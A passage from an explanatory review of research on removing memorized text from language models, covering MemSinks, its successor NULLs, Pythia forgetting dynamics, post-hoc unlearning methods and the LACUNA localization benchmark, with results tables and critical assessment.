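Even with the corrections, the condition hardly applies to a trained language model. It requires p to be smaller than c_min/c_max, so at p = 0.3 the most probable token could be at most about 3.3 times as likely as the least probable one. A model that gives one token a probability of 90% leaves an average of 0.0002% for each of the other 50,256 in GPT-2's vocabulary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so MemSinks can work without meeting it, as it did in the experiments. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that protection weakens as p rises, which is consistent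 with the failure at p = 0.7, but it can't be used to predict where the failure begins.

### Measuring learning and forgetting

Ghosal and colleagues also looked for the cycle in an actual training run. They trained on TinyStories again, with a single repeated sequence that appeared every 40 steps, and tracked the loss on that sequence under ordinary training and under MemSinks. For MemSinks, they measured the loss with the sequence's own sinks switched on, because that loss determines the size of the next update.

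Under ordinary training, the loss on the repeated sequence dropped each time it appeared and rose in between, and these swings were still large late in the run. With MemSinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower, as expected if the sinks retain the sequence between appearances. The result also supports the idea that the shared neurons learn less from later repetitions. The theorem doesn't include that effect because it bounds each update separately.

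The measurement follows only one sequence, and it doesn't show where the memory is stored because the shared neurons and the sinks were active together. The evidence for where it is stored comes from the earlier deletion experiments.

A study of the Pythia models, whose training data and many intermediate versions are public, provides independent evidence about what causes the forgetting. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) separated each change in a sequence's loss into contributions from the sequence itself, from other training data and from weight decay, a standard procedure that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They compared two groups of memorized sequences, those that occurred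 more than five times in the training data and those that occurred at most five times, with sequences that the model had not memorized.

For each contribution, they calculated its alignment with the direction that would lower the sequence's loss. The value is positive if the contribution helps the model predict the sequence and negative if it harms the prediction. In the model with 1 billion weights, the alignment of a sequence with its own updates was 0.3 to 0.4 for duplicated memorized sequences, about 0.25 for rare memorized ones and about 0.18 for the rest. Alignment with updates from other training data became negative for the duplicated memorized sequences after 256 steps and kept falling until the end of training, while it stayed near zero for all the other groups. The contribution of weight decay was also negative for the duplicated sequences.

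This supports the premise of MemSinks well, because other training does seem to keep overwriting the memory of repeated text. The damage was concentrated in the lowest layers. The same evidence also reveals that weight decay is a source of forgetting that the masks don't address. A mask stops an inactive sink from receiving gradients, but weight decay as usually implemented still shrinks the sink's weights.

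The same results suggest limits to the method. Training on other data did almost nothing to counteract the memorization of rare sequences, so the shared neurons might keep those memories indefinitely. This matters less for a method aimed at repeated text. The weaker forgetting in larger Pythia models is a bigger concern, and in the largest ones weight decay even helped memorization slightly on average. If shared neurons in large models forget less, the sinks lose part of their advantage.

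Eichin and colleagues also tested whether they could remove the memorized sequences afterward. In the 1-billion-weight model, setting about one in 50,000 of the eligible weights to zero stopped it from reciting any of the 64 sequences, while the loss on non-memorized sequences changed by less than 0.1. Most of these weights were in attention layers. With a single attention head in the first layer disabled, the model could recite only 6 of the 64 sequences, but that loss rose by about 0.25. The sequences were mostly natural English, so the result counts against the view that entanglement makes such removal impractical. But one wrong token is enough to fail the recitation test, and the model may still have predicted the sequences unusually well. The attention head may also help the model recall text stored elsewhere. If attention stores some of the text, MemSinks would leave that part behind,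 because its sinks are only in the MLPs.

The Pythia evidence also has weaknesses. Eichin and colleagues used 32 sequences per group and simulated single updates at saved points in training, without reconstructing the optimizer's momentum from earlier steps. Their models, which had up to 6.9 billion weights, were all trained in the ordinary way, so the study tests the forgetting that MemSinks relies on, not MemSinks itself.

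## Larger models, later tests and the comparison with post-hoc removal

Ghosal and colleagues had trained the small models only on children's stories, so they also tested MemSinks on larger models and a more realistic mix of text.

### MemSinks at a larger scale

Ghosal and colleagues trained two models using the design of SmolLM, an open family of small language models. They trained one with 360 million weights on 1 billion tokens and one with 1.7 billion weights on 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books and code. They added 5,000 TinyStories documents to represent the kind of scarce text that a developer might want to repeat.

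At each size, they compared ordinary training with repeated stories, ordinary training with each story shown once (deduplication), and MemSinks with repeated stories. The learning rate and weight decay were the same throughout. For MemSinks, they tried several sink pool sizes and several values of p.

Repetition improved the ordinary models on unseen stories, but they also memorized heavily, and their loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Deleting the sinks from the MemSinks models closed at least half of this gap, and the effect was stronger in a run with 20 repetitions. Their validation loss stayed close to that of the ordinary models trained with repeats, so they kept the benefit of repetition.

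Closing half of the gap still leaves considerable memorization of the repeated stories. If the loss on unseen stories is 1.5, the ordinary model's loss on the repeated ones would be 0.0075, and closing half the gap would raise it to about 0.75. The model would give the correct next token a typical probability of 47%, compared with 22% on an unseen story. It could hardly reproduce a long passage, but the repeated stories would still be easy to tell apart from new ones.

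The advantage of MemSinks over deduplication is less certain. Ghosal and colleagues write in their introduction that MemSinks significantly outperforms deduplication, but in the caption to the results they call it better or comparable. Deduplication is simpler, so MemSinks is worth using only if training on repeated text clearly improves performance on unseen text.

These runs were also short, at about 2.8 training tokens per weight for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. That is far more than the 0.05 in the small experiments but well below the usual 20, so the models may still have had many spare neurons.

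Ghosal and colleagues also describe the data inconsistently. For models of the same two sizes, they name TinyStories as the repeated domain in the paper but Wikipedia on the project page. The paper is more specific, since it gives the number of stories. Wikipedia would have been a more demanding test than simple synthetic stories.

### Practical limits

As in the small experiments, Ghosal and colleagues deleted all the sinks at once, so they did not test removing a single text. They measured success only by loss and did not try adversarial prompts, which an attacker designs to bring out hidden text.

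Near-copies in web data have different token hashes, so they get different IDs. This is a bigger problem than the 10% of random ID errors that the small model tolerated. A developer could group similar documents before training and give each group one ID, but this would add a processing step and group some documents wrongly.

Unlike post-hoc removal, MemSinks cannot be used on existing models, including open models that someone else trained. Ghosal and colleagues directly compared the two approaches only in the small models.

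### Separate sinks for each source

In June 2026, the same three researchers published a successor called Natively Unlearnable LLMs, or NULLs. The method assigns sinks to sources instead of exact texts. A source can be a single document, everything from one publisher, or a cluster of documents on one topic. Each source's label seeds the random number generator that chooses its sinks, so an edited copy of a document uses the same sinks if it has the same label.

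The larger change is that with NULLs the sinks stay in the model after training, whereas with MemSinks the developer deletes them and uses only the shared neurons. For each prompt, the NULLs system switches on one source's sinks. It chooses the source by computing an embedding of the prompt (a list of numbers that represents its content) and finding the source whose stored embedding is most similar. The developer removes a source by barring the system from selecting it, which changes no weights. Prompts about that source then activate the sinks of the next-closest source.

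For their main test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article activated 100 of the sinks, so p was 1.25%. For every 80 other articles that update a shared neuron, one updates a given sink. In the small MemSinks model, the ratio was about 3.3 to 1, so the sinks in NULLs are much better protected from forgetting.

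Switching off a source in this way leaves its text in the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the source's label could switch the sinks on again. A court that treats memorized text in the weights as a copy might not accept switching off the sinks as removal. Ghosal and colleagues describe a permanent alternative, setting the source's sinks to zero, but did not test it.

With the published settings, permanent deletion could handle a few requests but not thousands. With 6 million articles and p at 1.25%, about 75,000 articles share each sink. Zeroing one article's 100 sinks would remove an average of 1.25 sinks from any other article, which is probably harmless. But about 55 such deletions would zero half of the sink pool, and about 180 would zero nine-tenths.

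### Removing one Wikipedia article

The model trained on Wikipedia seven times, for about 32 billion tokens in total, although the batch size and number of steps that Ghosal and colleagues list would give only about 13 billion. Either total gives a ratio close to the usual 20 tokens per weight, so spare capacity is less of a concern here than in the MemSinks runs.

To test what the model could recall, Ghosal and colleagues took factual sentences from the articles and had GPT-5 turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. They scored each fact by its truth ratio:

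truth ratio = P(correct answer) / average P(wrong answer),

where each probability P is the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. A ratio above 1 counts as recall.

They sampled 200 facts that appear in several articles and 200 that appear in only one. Switching off an article's sinks hardly changed the ratios for shared facts. Most of the ratios for facts found only in that article fell toward zero, but some stayed high.

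A comparison model trained without the target articles helped explain the exceptions, because it could also predict some of the facts that appeared only in those articles, presumably from related text. On average, NULLs closely matched this model, losing the facts that it couldn't predict and keeping those that it could. This is a demanding test, because a method that suppressed the whole topic would also have lost the facts that the comparison model could predict.

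Ghosal and colleagues also tried two post-hoc methods on an ordinary model, running each for up to five passes over the target article. They used gradient ascent, which reverses training, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the article as an answer to avoid. Both damaged the model's recall of facts from related articles about as fast as they removed the target. The comparison left out newer methods such as SimNPO, a successor to NPO, and methods that search for particular neurons or weights.

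Further runs on a quarter of Wikipedia tested the effect of the sink pool's size. When more articles shared each sink, the model retained less of each article, and slightly more article-specific knowledge leaked into the shared neurons. Giving each article 250 sinks instead of 50, with the same degree of overlap, raised the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8 when the sinks were on, but had no consistent effect on how well removal worked.

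### Removing the Harry Potter books

In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 3.8 billion tokens from the seven Harry Potter books and C4, a large collection of web pages. They sorted the web pages into 5,000 topic clusters and treated the books as one more cluster. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web pages alone.

With the books' sinks switched off, the NULLs model matched the comparison model in its loss on the books and its answers to 200 questions about them. It was also about as resistant to adversarial prompts. Ghosal and colleagues then trained both models on part of the books and measured the loss on the rest. The NULLs model relearned the books at about the same rate as the comparison model, which had never trained on them. Further training reversed the effect of NPO within 10 steps.

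These results address the extraction test that the 2025 paper left for later, but the model may not have memorized the books very well. In a published sample with the sinks on, it continued the famous opening sentence with a garbled passage full of names from the series. The experiment therefore tests the removal of knowledge about the books better than the removal of text that a model can recite. The relearning test assumes that the attacker cannot switch the books' sinks back on, which is reasonable for a company's hosted model but not for one with public weights.

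### General ability and remaining gaps

To check general ability, Ghosal and colleagues compared NULLs with an ordinary model of the same size on four multiple-choice tests.

| Test | NULLs | Ordinary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.8% | 43.4% | about 25% |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 53.0% | 51.0% | 50% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 64.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
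| SciQ (science questions) | 63.9% | 63.1% | 25% |

The differences are about as small as the statistical uncertainty, 1 to 1.6 percentage points per score. The two models were also about equally good at recalling article-specific facts. But both models are weak, and on Winogrande they barely beat guessing, so these tests could miss a loss of ability that would show up in a stronger model.

NULLs solves selective removal for sources that the developer defined before training. Removing text spread across several of those sources remains an open problem. If a hundred websites copy a news article and each website is its own source, the shared neurons will train on the article a hundred times under different labels. The mechanism that preserves common knowledge would then tend to preserve the article too.

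Ghosal and colleagues also leave open how to train a NULLs model further, for example to follow instructions, without spreading the sources' contents into other weights. Prompts that draw on several sources are also difficult, because the system activates only one source's sinks. The researchers have not tested models much larger than 1 billion weights.

The same three researchers wrote both papers, and no independent replication of MemSinks or NULLs appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest outside test is of a variant without sequence IDs, which Shilov and colleagues tried alongside SGTM.

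### How post-hoc removal compares

The approaches differ in what they require from the developer as well as in how well they remove text.

| | Post-hoc removal | MemSinks | NULLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to choose it | After training | Before training | Before training |
| What it can remove | Any text the developer can specify | All text stored in the sinks, together | Any source defined before training |
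| Work for each removal | A search for weights, further training, or both | None after the sinks are gone | A change to the list of available sources |
| Main risk | Damage to other knowledge, or recovery of the text | Memory left in the shared parts | Text left in the weights, or spread over several sources |

Post-hoc methods have also improved since the 2025 comparison. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes one that stopped all observed recitation in the family of small models that Sakarvadia and colleagues used. Accuracy on arithmetic stayed close to the original level, whereas Hard Concrete and similar methods caused a large drop. The method also worked on trigger passages, on which many of the alternatives failed completely, and it adds very little computation when the model runs. Like the Pythia result of Eichin and colleagues, however, this result shows only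 that recitation stopped, so the memorized text may still be in the model.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, July 2026), from Mila and McGill University in Montreal, introduces a way to check whether post-hoc methods change the weights that store a text. The researchers planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and used gradient masking so that each group updated only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text still updated all the weights. When each group updated only 1% or 2%, the models memorized too little to be useful for the test.

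Boglioni and colleagues then tried to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three. AlphaEdit changes MLP weights in layers thought to store facts and is designed to protect other knowledge. MemFlex uses gradients to select the parts of the model to retrain, and SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers without selecting any weights first. As an upper limit, they added an "oracle", a simple method that is given the correct locations and changes only those weights.

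Boglioni and colleagues measured localization precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set scores higher than one from outside it on a measure of how the removal changed each weight. Chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500 and SimNPO 0.515, even though each method was scored with the measure of change that favored it most. The oracle scored 0.915, mainly because its design let it change only weights in the correct set.

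The more informative question is whether knowing the location improves removal. The table gives the share of answer tokens that the smaller model still predicted correctly after removal.

| Personal detail | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 63.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| Phone number | 39.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| Birth city | 56.6% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
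| Driver's license | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The oracle was clearly best for email addresses, but MemFlex and SimNPO removed phone numbers more completely than it did. In the larger model, the oracle left 11.0% of phone number tokens, while SimNPO left 1.1%. A method can therefore suppress an answer well without concentrating its changes on the weights that store it.

In the larger model, however, the oracle did much less damage than SimNPO. SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of detail. With the oracle, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.7.

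Boglioni and colleagues also trained the treated models on other people's details, then asked for the removed details up to 200 times per person. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Knowing the location most consistently helped preserve general ability, while how much it helped make removal last depended on the type of data.

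This supports deciding before training where data will be stored, and Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights or modules for that reason. But they did not test MemSinks. They used gradient masking to force the data into chosen weights and further training to remove it, and MemSinks uses neither. The planted details were also short facts about invented people, which have little of the overlap with general language that makes a repeated story hard to remove.
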